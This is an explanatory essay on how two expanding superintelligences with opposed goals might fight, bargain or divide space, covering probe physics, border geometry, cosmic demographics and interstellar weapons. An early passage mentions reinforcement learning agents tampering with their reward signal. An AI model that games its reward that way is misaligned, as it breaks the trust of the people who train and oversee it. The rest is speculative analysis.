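# War, Bargaining and Territory When Two Expanding Superintelligences Meet in Space

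## Two superintelligences that want the same region of space

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Suppose that two arise far apart, perhaps in different galaxies, with different and stable goals, and that each spreads outward using machines that copy themselves. If nothing stops them, they eventually meet and want the same matter and energy. They could fight over it, divide it, or merge into one system that serves a compromise between their goals. The outcome depends partly on physics, above all on how hard it is to attack across such distances. It also depends on what each side knows about the other and what it can credibly promise or threaten, which economists and political scientists study in bargaining theory. Nobody has observed such a meeting, so the evidence consists of arguments, calculations and models, mostly by a small number of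 people.

### Goals, probes and swarms

Writers usually describe a superintelligence's goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Saying that a system "wants" paperclips is shorthand for saying that it picks the action it estimates will lead to the highest expected number. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on the dangers of advanced AI, discusses this kind of system and excludes the reinforcement learning agents of its day, whose only goal was to maximise a reward signal. Such an agent might discover that tampering with the signal is the easiest way to get a high reward, whereas a system whose utility function counts actual paperclips gains nothing by deceiving itself about how many there are. Real AI systems may never contain an explicit utility function, but the scenario only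 requires a system's choices to stay consistent enough over millions of years for an observer to describe them as if it had one.

Each superintelligence expands by sending out self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local matter and send them on. Much of the literature calls them "von Neumann probes", after the mathematician John von Neumann. A probe that lands on an asteroid can multiply there into a swarm, which here means a large population of small self-replicating machines, with parts down to nanometre scale, all acting for one superintelligence. The swarm gathers sunlight, mines, builds factories and computers, and launches the next probes. The outer edge of one side's expansion is its front, and the surface along which two fronts have met is the border.

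Why would a machine with some particular job to do want another galaxy? The usual answer comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), who argued for two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so that a system of enormous ability might care about nothing except paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because the same things are useful to all of them. Matter and energy are the plainest case. More iron makes more paperclips, and even a system that wants only to keep one small object safe can use a further star to power another layer of defences around it. Impatience need not remove the motive. To a system that discounts the future heavily, a star acquired in a hundred million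 years is worth next to nothing today, but so is the cost of a probe that it launches shortly before then. (A very long flight between launch and arrival would still put such a system off.)

A system may also want distant matter only to keep it from others. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) pointed out that a civilisation content to leave the universe empty may still fear that a rival will take distant galaxies and use them against it. Sending probes takes few resources, and arriving first removes the risk. The physicist Jay Olson similarly concluded in *Capturing the cosmos* that people who oppose cosmic expansion on principle would have to send out their own probes and stop everyone else's from settling to make their view prevail for good.

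Some researchers doubt that the motive is so general. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis on an agent with randomly selected desires. It finds biases towards leaving less to chance and preserving one's present desires, but no better than even odds that such an agent would seek resources. Critics reply that these models include no action resembling resource acquisition, which serves to put an agent in a better position for later choices. Olson thinks expansion is unlikely to start through a failure to set limits, because an instruction confining an AI to a small region of spacetime ought to be much easier to write than one telling it to make everyone happy. Both doubts concern how often expanding superintelligences would arise, and leave open what two of them would do on meeting. This scenario assumes that both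 systems have open-ended goals, such as making paperclips, for which no quantity of iron is enough.

### Whether the expansion is physically possible

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in detail that it is. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to work out what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build, without forecasting that anyone will build it. They assume that people can eventually reproduce, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task.

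They judged that the replicator, the part that has to arrive and start copying itself, would weigh 30 grams. This is between the weights of a 1980 design, at 500 tons, and a proposed molecular assembler lighter than any bacterium. They relied on the example of the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large structure using solar power.

Stopping is the expensive part. A fixed launcher at home, such as an electromagnetic gun, can accelerate the probe, but for braking at the far end Armstrong and Sandberg allow it only the fuel it carries. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change of speed, Δv, that it can manage:

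Δv = c × tanh[ (I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁) ]

Here c is the speed of light, I is the rocket's specific impulse (in effect, its exhaust speed), m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass after. For a fusion rocket, I is about 8 per cent of c, so braking from 80 per cent of light speed requires a starting mass some 450,000 times the final mass. A probe delivering 30 grams of replicator must therefore weigh nearly 14 tons before braking. At 99 per cent of light speed, a fusion probe would weigh more than a billion tons, so the calculation for that speed uses antimatter instead.

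The energy for the launches comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors in orbit around a star. Armstrong and Sandberg would make it out of the planet Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels on the surface powers the first mining. A tenth of the energy throws material into space, where factories turn it into collectors, and these beam power back to the planet for more mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit, the feedback makes growth exponential, and the planet is gone in a little over 31 years. The launches themselves then take hours:

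| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, using all the collectors' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | fusion | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These totals allow two probes for each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, where a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram can destroy a probe. In a later talk, *Game Theory with Aliens on the Largest Scales*, Sandberg listed the requirements as one star, one small planet or fairly large asteroid, self-replicating robots, forty years of building, an afternoon of launching and some billion years of waiting.

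The result holds even if the payload is much heavier. With the 500-ton replicator, the launches take between about 900 and 11,000 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg identify dust and rocket efficiency as the weak points. If large dust particles were ten times as dense as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the Local Group, the small cluster that contains the Milky Way and Andromeda. The calculation also assumes that the replicator exists. It shows that expansion takes few resources for anyone who has such a machine, but leaves open how hard the machine is to build.

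### Opposed goals and common losses

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain always equals the other's loss. If one superintelligence wants paperclips and the other wants staples, choosing a border between them is zero-sum, because an atom in a paperclip is not available for a staple. The possibility of war makes the overall game non-zero-sum, because fighting spends energy on weapons and scatters or ruins matter that either side could have used. Both sides can therefore finish with less than they would have had under some peaceful division.

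Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) describes almost the same pair, a paperclip AI from Earth and a thumbtack AI from Andromeda, and lists what they would risk by fighting. The loser might be wiped out. Both would divert resources to arms. The winner could be so weakened that a third party destroys it. A superintelligence facing defeat might do something desperate, at the extreme setting off a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe, though nobody knows whether physics permits this. Alexander adds that if both sides could predict who would win, fighting would be redundant. Rob Wiblin made a stronger claim in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that a paperclip maximiser would end up with fewer paperclips by invading its neighbours than by converting its own galaxy and defending it. That requires attack to take far more resources than defence.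 The argument here needs only that war destroys something both sides could have used, which is enough to stop the game being zero-sum.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If a war would leave the border in a certain place, drawing it there without fighting is a Pareto improvement, because both sides keep the resources the war would have consumed. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no such improvement remains. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* explains this as the condition in which one party can gain only if another gives something up. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each side, such that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

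An outcome that is better for everyone may not be an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the equilibrium even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Peace between superintelligences could be unstable in the same way if each would gain by attacking a neighbour that had disarmed. It is much harder to show that the two sides would reach a peaceful division and keep to it than to show that some such division is better than war for both, which is easy.

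### The example of A and B

Superintelligence A wants as many paperclips as possible, and superintelligence B wants as many staples as possible. Their fronts have met, and both claim the same region of space. The region is worth 100 units to each of them, and any part of it is worth a proportionate share. If they fight, A wins the entire region with probability 0.6, and B wins it with probability 0.4. Each loses 15 units by fighting, whichever side wins.

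One unit is a hundredth of the paperclips that the region could yield for A, and a hundredth of the staples for B. A's loss of 15 units from fighting is therefore the number of paperclips it could have made with the resources it uses or loses in the war. The numbers are invented, though the odds are the same as in Alexander's story. The goals are deliberately silly. Neither system hates the other or cares what happens to it, and each objects only to the other using steel that it could use itself.

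### How the question arose

In August 1997, members of a transhumanist mailing list argued about how superintelligences would deal with one another. They called such a being a "Power", a term that the Transhuman Page's glossary traces to Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), later a prominent writer on AI risk, doubted that game theory would apply to Powers, because it assumes ignorance and conflicting goals. He suggested that two Powers in a Prisoner's Dilemma might each adopt a line of reasoning certain to match the other's, and so reach the same decision. Sandberg (1997) replied that even Powers cannot know everything, and that game theory still applies when information is limited. The economist Robin Hanson (1997) expected game theory to matter more than before, since the players would be more rational and better at keeping their plans separate from the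 image they present. Nick Bostrom (1997) agreed, but suspected that Earth might produce only one superintelligence, which would then have no one to play against. That would not rule out a rival from another galaxy. Distance favours Sandberg's and Hanson's view, because two systems that grew up millions of light years apart have only old information about each other, and each has reason to control what the other can see.

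Later writers asked what such systems might agree on. Dai (2008) proposed in *trade or merge?* that two AIs might do better to build a joint successor than to trade. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) applied game theory in *Hunters in the dark* to the "deadly probes" scenario, in which replicators wipe out young civilisations. In a 2021 talk, published by the Foresight Institute as *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg discussed whole expanding spheres and named conditions that would stop a war, including a defender's advantage. Essays from 2025 and 2026 turned to the weapons. Wiblin's video retells an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which favours the defender in a war between galaxies. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) starts from the premise, shared by three earlier companion articles, that a sufficiently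 advanced civilisation can strike across intergalactic distances.

### What the discussion assumes

Nearly all of this work keeps to known physics. Wiblin rules out wormholes, time machines and faster-than-light travel, and the conclusions depend on that. If wormholes worked, for instance, distance would no longer protect anyone, because an attacker could send one end into enemy territory aboard a single probe and bring an army through it.

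The discussion also assumes that both sides are technologically mature, with nothing useful left to invent. They therefore have equally good weapons but not necessarily equal resources, and A's better odds in the example could come from having more matter and energy near the disputed region. The last assumption is that every part of a swarm keeps serving the same goal, even when the parts are so far apart that a question and its reply take millions of years to exchange. This assumption concerns engineering rather than the laws of nature, and it is probably the least secure of the three.

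## Where and when the two expansions meet

How much space A and B each hold when they meet depends on how far apart they began, how fast their fronts travel and which of them started first. Suppose for the moment that space is flat and does not expand, and that both fronts travel at the same speed v. A starts at time zero and B starts T years later. A's front reaches any given point after (distance to A)/v years, and B's front gets there after T + (distance to B)/v years. The fronts arrive together wherever

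(distance to A) − (distance to B) = vT

These points form one sheet of a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the origin of the side that started later. If both sides start at the same time, the border is a plane halfway between their origins. If vT is at least the distance between the origins, A's front reaches B's origin by the time B would launch, and no border forms.

### A worked example

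Suppose the two origins are 1,000 million light-years apart, both fronts travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, c, and B starts 250 million years after A. A's front then covers a distance vT of 200 million light-years before B starts. On the straight line between the origins, the distances the two fronts travel must add up to 1,000 million light-years and differ by 200 million, so they meet 600 million light-years from A's origin and 400 million from B's, 750 million years after A's start. Contact happens later everywhere else, as the border spreads outwards from this first point. Each extra million years of delay moves the first meeting point 400,000 light-years closer to B's origin.

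How much notice does either side get? The light from B's launch travels towards A while A's front travels towards B, and they cross about 694 million years after A's start. Machines at A's front therefore see B's launch some 56 million years before contact. In general, the warning is

warning = d × (c − v) / [v × (c + v)]

where d is the distance from B's origin to the meeting point. With the same origins and the same delay, fronts moving at half the speed of light would give A's machines 292 million years of warning. At 99 per cent they would have less than 2 million years, and at 99.9 per cent about 190,000. As v approaches c the warning shrinks to nothing, because B's probes arrive almost together with the light that reveals them. (B's machines do a little better in the original example. They see A's launch 83 million years ahead, since A's light has had longer to draw away from A's probes.)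 Whether 56 million years is a long time for a defender depends on the weapons.

Light from B's launch reaches A's home 1,250 million years after A's start, which is 500 million years after the fronts meet. News of the contact takes 600 million years to reach A's home, and a reply takes another 600 million to reach the border.

### The border in an expanding universe

Space stretches by only about 5 per cent in 750 million years, so the flat calculation is nearly right for this example, but it fails for origins several billion light-years apart. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) covers that case. Olson assumes that matter is spread evenly on large scales, that the origins are more than about 250 million light-years apart, and that both fronts move at the same constant speed relative to the galaxies around them. He also assumes that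 whoever reaches a galaxy first owns all of it, and that neither side wants to share or fight. The two sides would therefore stop at the border he calculates, which makes it a useful baseline for asking what either could gain by pushing on.

Olson used co-moving coordinates. These work like a grid drawn on a rubber sheet: the grid stretches with space, so a galaxy keeps the same coordinates while its distance from other galaxies grows. The scale factor a(t) records how far the grid has stretched, with a = 1 today. A front moving at speed v covers a co-moving distance of

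r = ∫ (v / a) dt

As the scale factor a increases, each further year of travel adds less to the comoving distance r, and because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, r never passes a fixed limit. For a light beam leaving today, the limit is about 16.7 billion light-years, and for a front moving at speed v, it is v/c times that. Two sides may therefore start so far apart that they never meet.

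If they do touch, the border is again one sheet of a hyperboloid. The only change to the rule is that the co-moving distance A's front has already covered when B starts takes the place of vT. Write k for half that distance, h for half the separation of the origins and R for B's maximum reach. B's final territory then has the volume

V = π (h − k) [3R²(h + k) − (h − k)²(h + k) + 2R³] / 3h

and A keeps a larger sphere with a piece missing.

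Olson applied this to a young civilisation that looks through its telescopes, sees another one just beginning to expand, and launches its own probes at once. The sight is already out of date. If the light took billions of years to arrive, the rival's front has been following it all that time. For a separation of 3 billion light-years, Olson's formulas give the newcomer the following:

| Speed of both fronts (share of light speed) | Newcomer's territory, compared with having no rival | Newcomer's territory, compared with everything light could reach |
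|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 27% | 5.9% |
| 75% | 16% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 6% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The newcomer does best if the top speed that technology allows everyone is around 75 per cent of light speed. Above that, better engines help the rival more than the newcomer. The newcomer still has no reason to fly below the limit, since a rival already under way would not slow down to match. The distance to the rival matters little. Olson found that moving the rival from just outside our supercluster to 8 billion light-years away changes the newcomer's final volume only by a factor of about two.

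Two visible rivals can trap a newcomer. Olson calls a civilisation "trapped" if it meets a border in every direction before reaching its maximum distance. With two rivals 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens when the shared expansion speed exceeds 76 per cent of light speed. If the rivals lie on opposite sides of the sky, the threshold falls to 29 per cent. Both cases are favourable to the newcomer, because they assume that it sees its rivals at the very start of their expansion and that no unseen rivals are on their way.

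A smooth front seems to be a good approximation even though galaxies come in clusters and filaments. Olson tested this on 44,215 galaxies from a large cosmological simulation, with probes limited to jumps of 60 million light-years between galaxies, and found that the shortest route was on average only 1.1 per cent longer than a straight line. He also expects the border to be thin. Self-replicating probes can fill a galaxy in less time than they need to cross to the next one, so few galaxies would end up with machines from both sides.

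### Unequal speeds

If the two fronts travel at different speeds, the border between them bends around the slower side. In flat, static space, the faster side eventually surrounds it. Suppose A and B start expanding at the same time from homes 1,000 million light-years apart, with A's front moving at 80 per cent of light speed and B's at 40 per cent. The fronts meet 667 million light-years from A's home and 333 million from B's. A's machines then travel around B's territory and close it off about 1,400 million light-years behind B's home. After that, B can gain galaxies only by taking them from A. In an expanding universe, the slower side can avoid being surrounded if both fronts reach their limits first.

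Technologically mature sides should have nearly the same top speed, though one could be slightly faster if it is willing to use more energy per launch.

### How far apart the origins might be

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate how far apart expanding civilisations begin. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and prevents others from arising there. The definition fits a superintelligence that turns galaxies into paperclips.

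Hanson and colleagues ask why humans seem to have appeared so early. Evolution may have had to pass several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows in proportion to t^n. This strongly favours long-lived planets, and since many stars will outlast the Sun by hundreds or thousands of times, most advanced life should appear in the far future. Their explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who arises in empty space has to do so before then.

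The model has three adjustable numbers, which are a power n, a timescale and an expansion speed. Hanson and colleagues take n from the timing of events in Earth's history, and fix the timescale by treating today as a typical date for such a civilisation to be born. They infer the speed from the fact that we see no huge altered regions in the sky. We would probably see them if fronts were slow, whereas if fronts are fast, most civilisations near enough for us to see would already have arrived here, and we would not exist to look. They conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

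On these estimates, such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the same estimates' galaxy density, that many galaxies would fill a cube about 370 million to 2.5 billion light-years on each side, so the separation in the worked example above is ordinary. An expansion starting from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Waits also vary widely within a single scenario. With n at 6 and fronts moving at half the speed of light, the middle half of civilisations wait between 490 million and 2.2 billion years for first contact, and one in a hundred waits less than 19 million. At least three quarters of civilisations in that scenario can see a rival when they launch.

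Hanson and colleagues write that civilisations that meet "might fight over volumes, or maintain peaceful borders". The galaxy counts assume that each civilisation keeps what it held at contact.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They argue that humans appeared when they did because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life, which was then fairly likely to evolve. They do not claim to have refuted the older model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* lists their proposal among the alternatives but still describes hard steps as attractive, partly because they give the simplest explanation of why we see no other intelligent life. If Mills and colleagues are right, human earliness is much less puzzling,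 and the main reason for believing in a deadline is much weaker.

A different objection concerns how to reason from our own existence. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) rebuilt the model and got opposite answers from two standard rules. The first rule is to reason as if one were drawn at random from all possible observers. It favours universes with many civilisations like ours and makes rivals within reach almost certain. The second is to reason as if one were drawn only from observers who actually exist. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use this second rule, but Cook found that it gives about an 85 per cent chance of no rivals within reach, unless planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. After Hanson replied, Cook conceded that the assumptions about the number of hard steps had been naive, but maintained that the deadline explains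 too little to support the original result. Philosophers have not settled which rule is correct, so better telescopes will not resolve the disagreement.

The estimate of speed depends on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine expansion may be hard to see, in which case an ordinary-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that if altered regions look only subtly different from the rest, we can learn nothing about speed from the sky.

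Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, drops the hard steps and asks how rare expansions would have to be for the universe not to be full already. His model needs only the rate at which galaxies start expansions, the speed of those expansions and the earliest date they can begin, which he sets at 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe is full by now if about one galaxy in a million has ever started an expansion. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. With the galaxy density Kipping uses, these rates put neighbouring origins very roughly 1.5 billion and 15 billion light-years apart. The true rate could be far below these thresholds, in which case A may never meet anyone. The case for contact within a couple of billion years therefore rests mostly on Hanson and colleagues' interpretation of a single data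 point, the date humans appeared.

### Starting early and acting alone

In all of these calculations, a head start gains territory. In simulations by Hanson and colleagues, the earliest civilisations tend to end up with the largest volumes, with small late ones in the gaps between them. Waiting for better engines recovers only part of the loss. If B starts 250 million years late but travels at 99 per cent of light speed against A's 80 per cent, its higher speed moves the meeting point just 42 million light-years in its favour, less than half the distance it lost by starting late. *To reduce astronomical waste*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that those who left earlier hold the space nearby and may refuse to let faster probes through.

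A side can combine the two approaches by expanding slowly nearby at first and using the resources gained there to send fast probes a long way, which Sandberg (2018) found effective in *Space races*. He also found that when two groups of the same species race and can see what each other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. Two superintelligences from distant galaxies cannot see each other's actions in this way.

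At the moment of contact in the worked example, A's machines are 400 million light-years from B's home, so they see it as it was 400 million years earlier, only 100 million years into an expansion that has now lasted 500 million. B's machines see A's home 150 million years into an expansion that has lasted 750 million. Each side can calculate how much the other has probably grown since then, but can only guess what the other has built or decided.

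Most colonies would also be unable to ask their home galaxy for instructions. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how the expansion of space limits communication between a colony and its home galaxy. For a front launched today at 80 per cent of light speed, a new colony can send a message home and get an answer only if it lies within about 5 billion light-years of home, a region that holds 6 per cent of the final territory. In 83 per cent of the territory, a new colony cannot get even one message home. A superintelligence that cares only about events in its home galaxy gains nothing from colonies that can never send anything back, so it has a reason to stop expanding and would not contest a border that far away. A paperclip maximiser would contest it, because it values paperclips wherever they are.

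Such a system has to send its policy towards strangers with the probes, or let the machines at the front work one out and rely on distant copies still sharing its goal. A's home can transmit revised orders after the launch, but in the worked example they must leave within 150 million years of A's start to reach the border by the time of contact, which is 100 million years before B launches its first probe.

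## Attack and defence over interstellar distances

The machines at a border have to hold it on orders that may be hundreds of millions of years old. How well they can do this depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to take territory with those a defender needs to keep it. If taking a galaxy requires a thousand times the resources of holding it, the situation is defence-dominant, and the only neighbours with any reason to attack are those that have vastly more resources or don't care how much they use. If the two amounts are close, a border is safe only until one side thinks it has found a good moment to strike.

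The most detailed attempt to work out the balance is Beren Millidge's essay of November 2025, which Wiblin retells in his video. Millidge warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about particular points, and he is wrong about several. He imagines two civilisations that each use the energy of a whole galaxy (Kardashev III, or K3). One holds the Milky Way and the other attacks from Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Both are technologically mature, and they are equal to within a factor of ten. The distance fits A and B, since two sides that share a border would hold neighbouring galaxies a few million light-years apart, however far away their homes are.

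### Lasers

An attacker with a Dyson swarm around every star already has the power supply for a laser. The laser would be a phased array, a large number of small emitters timed so that their waves reinforce one another in a chosen direction. Millidge supposes that the attacker can focus 10^35 watts on one spot, which is only about a hundredth of the light that the Milky Way's stars give off. Blowing the Earth apart for good takes roughly 10^32 joules. Millidge says this would take 10 microseconds and Wiblin says "a few microseconds", but at 10^35 watts it would take a millisecond, which is still almost instant.

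His mistake about focusing is more serious. Even a perfect beam spreads out, because light is a wave, and the narrower the opening it leaves from, the faster it spreads:

spot radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / aperture

Millidge thinks that apertures thousands of kilometres across would be enough to hit regions a few hundred kilometres in radius. But for infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre, a 1,000 km aperture gives a spot about 30 million km in radius. A spot 100 km in radius needs an aperture of about 300 million km, twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

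Elsewhere in the same essay, Millidge correctly says that a telescope array would have to be about 100 AU across to pick out a one-kilometre detail in Andromeda, and the same formula applies to lasers. Thomas, LeBaron and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check in *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search*, which looks for laser signals from nearby galaxies. They calculate that a 10 km array in Andromeda would light up a patch roughly 10 AU wide at the Earth. An array a hundred times wider would shrink that to a tenth of an AU, which agrees with the formula to within a small factor. An anonymous web page, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also objects to the focusing claim, but puts the error at ten orders of magnitude when it is about five.

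The correction is a smaller problem for the attacker than it seems, because a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun is already 2 AU wide and would cover the required area. The attacker would still have to keep emitters 300 million km apart in step to within a fraction of a wavelength. Nobody knows how to do this, though no law of physics forbids it. A 1,000 km array would fail anyway, because each square metre would have to shine nearly eight million times as brightly as the Sun's surface to send out the Sun's whole output.

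Two smaller objections change little. The first, from the anonymous critique, is that an array spanning a galaxy could not synchronise itself during a battle, because signals cross a galaxy too slowly. The stars would not need to synchronise during the battle if each had its own array and a firing schedule fixed long beforehand. About 260 million Sun-like stars could put 10^35 watts on the same spot this way. The second is that Millidge assumes 99.9 per cent of the power arrives, whereas the dust measurements that Thomas and colleagues cite imply a loss of about 15 to 45 per cent between Andromeda and the Earth. With that loss, a target that would have been destroyed in one millisecond would take up to two.

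### Hitting something that moves

The defender gets no warning of a laser attack, because no signal can outrun the beam. But the attacker has to aim at the target as it appeared 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets follow predictable paths over those 5 million years, so the attacker can easily hit anything tied to them, such as Dyson swarms or machinery around the black hole at the galaxy's centre, but would struggle to hit a habitat that changes course at random.

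A small change of course is enough. Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by 30 metres a second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, just after the light that the attacker will use for aiming has left it. Ignoring gravity, it will be half a light-year from its expected position when the beam arrives, in a direction the attacker does not know. If the attacker spreads all 10^35 watts over the disc where the habitat might be, the habitat receives about as much light as the Earth gets from the Sun. The attacker does better to sweep a narrow beam across the disc. For a single habitat, it takes about eight months to deliver enough energy to vaporise a metre of rock everywhere on the disc. Sweeping the whole face of the galaxy would take some 7 billion years, or 70 million if the attacker used all the light of its own galaxy, and thicker shielding lengthens both times in proportion. With the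 fusion rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed for braking, changing course uses up about a millionth of the habitat's mass.

Millidge therefore advises a defender to remove the hydrogen from its stars and distribute it among billions of habitats on irregular orbits, each with enough fuel for billions of years. Anything that has to stay near a star or black hole should be expendable. The defender should also keep cold, hidden reserves of industry and sensors, since the attacker will have spent millions of years mapping everything that gives off light or heat.

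This arrangement makes energy collection less efficient and slows large minds, because their parts are further apart and signals take longer to pass between them. A defender cannot wait until it sees a threat before adopting it, since the threat arrives at the speed of light and the equipment behind it looks just like equipment for sending power around a galaxy in peacetime. One commentator who otherwise favours the defender regards the lost efficiency as the main weakness of that position, because a defender that wants to be safe must do without the most efficient megastructures if they cannot dodge.

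Millidge also suggests sheltering valuable machinery behind a black hole, which would not work, as the anonymous critique argues. A black hole bends passing light inwards, so rays from a distant source meet again on the far side. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, the rays start to meet well within one AU, and beyond that distance the line directly behind it is brighter than its surroundings. The critique is less convincing when it objects that a dispersed civilisation gives off as much waste heat as a concentrated one. This is true, but a heat map 5 million years out of date cannot be used to aim a laser. Waste heat matters much more when the weapon can steer.

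### Projectiles

A relativistic kill vehicle is a solid object thrown at a large fraction of the speed of light. It needs no explosive because its kinetic energy is so large. One tonne moving at 90 per cent of light speed carries the energy of about 28 gigatons of TNT. For comparison, *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013), a study of deterrence between civilisations, cites an estimate of 6.5 gigatons for all the world's nuclear weapons.

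Such a projectile uses far more energy than a laser to do the same damage, and its mass cannot be recovered, but it can observe what lies ahead. Millidge expects it to set out towards a broad region, map the defender's galaxy during the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of flight, choose a target and keep correcting its course until impact. It would have to correct its course anyway, because fast craft pick up electric charge from the gas they run into and magnetic fields between the stars then bend their paths, as *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017) explains. Near the end, each projectile would split into many small ones to fill the space around the target.

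The defender has time to respond because projectiles travel slower than light. The warning time is the projectile's travel time minus the light's travel time. At 90 per cent of light speed, this is one ninth of the light's travel time, so the Milky Way would have up to 278,000 years' notice of a launch from Andromeda (Millidge and Wiblin both say 250,000). At 99 per cent, it would have about 25,000 years. If nobody notices a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed until it passes an outpost one light-year away, the target has about 40 days.

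The outcome therefore depends on how early the defender detects the attack. An attacker can keep its projectiles cold, radiate their waste heat backward and hide the launches among its ordinary industrial activity. A defender can build enormous telescopes, place radar stations and sentinels far outside its galaxy, and scatter dust along the likely approaches. Near light speed, a single speck can wreck a probe, so even a thin cloud would damage the projectiles and make them glow.

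A fast projectile may also be impossible to hide completely. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, show that a fast object scatters the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang and shifts its frequency recognisably. They were considering large spacecraft, and something the size of a golf ball would be much fainter. Millidge thinks this contest probably favours the defender, though he says this is not guaranteed, and much of his conclusion rests on that judgement. A poorly equipped defender would certainly lose. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might spot an approaching fusion-powered probe, moving at only 12 per cent of light speed, between 12 and 24 hours before it hit.

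Once the defender has found a projectile, it only needs to make the projectile miss. A laser can blind the sensors, disable the steering and boil off some of the surface, so that the escaping vapour pushes the projectile sideways. The anonymous critique doubts that this takes little energy. In its example, a projectile of a million tonnes, moving at 90 per cent of light speed, is one light-hour from its target, 4,000 seconds before impact. To make it miss by 100 km, the defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres a second, which would take about 10^20 joules, according to the critique. The projectile carries about 10^26 joules, all of which the attacker had to supply, so deflection takes about a millionth as much energy as the attack.

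The example also makes defence look too easy. By the time light that left the projectile one light-hour away reaches the target, the projectile is 400 seconds from impact, and the defender's laser cannot reach it until about 200 seconds before impact. The push must then be at least twenty times as strong, but it still takes less than a ten-thousandth of the projectile's energy. Focusing the laser is easy at this range, since the 1,000 km aperture that made a spot 0.2 AU in radius at Andromeda makes one 1.3 metres in radius at a light-hour.

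The defender, then, has an enormous energy advantage against each projectile, but too many arriving together could overwhelm its lasers. Millidge estimates that the lasers around one star could handle hundreds or thousands of projectiles a second, and that an attacker could launch trillions or quintillions. The attacker would concentrate its fire on one region and overwhelm the lasers there, and the rest of the galaxy would be too far away to help. Lasers around all of the galaxy's hundred billion or so stars could handle a quintillion projectiles in about three hours, but only if the attack came evenly from all sides. Concentrated fire will destroy some targets, but dispersed habitats give it little to destroy in any one place, so wearing down a whole galaxy this way would be slow and take a lot of resources.

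### Invasion fleets and infiltrating probes

To take territory, an attacker must eventually send something that can stop there. Wiblin says that an invasion fleet needs "basically the same amount again" of equipment to slow down as to speed up. For rockets this estimate is far too low, since nearly all the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe is braking fuel. The braking exhaust also points towards the defender, and Millidge expects a large fleet to spend thousands of years slowing down in full view. The fleet would then face a defender with all its industry nearby, while the fleet's own supplies were millions of years away.

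Ships can avoid carrying braking fuel by using a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (2017) calls the requirements "daunting": a current of about a million amperes, working against gas that usually has less than one particle per cubic centimetre. The drag also fades as the craft slows. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) finds that slowing to planets' orbital speeds takes a long time, and recommends magnetic sails for missions that do not need to go that slowly, but an invader does. Millidge adds that the drag would make the gas glow, so the sail would be visible too. Sails therefore weaken his argument about fuel but not his argument about stealth.

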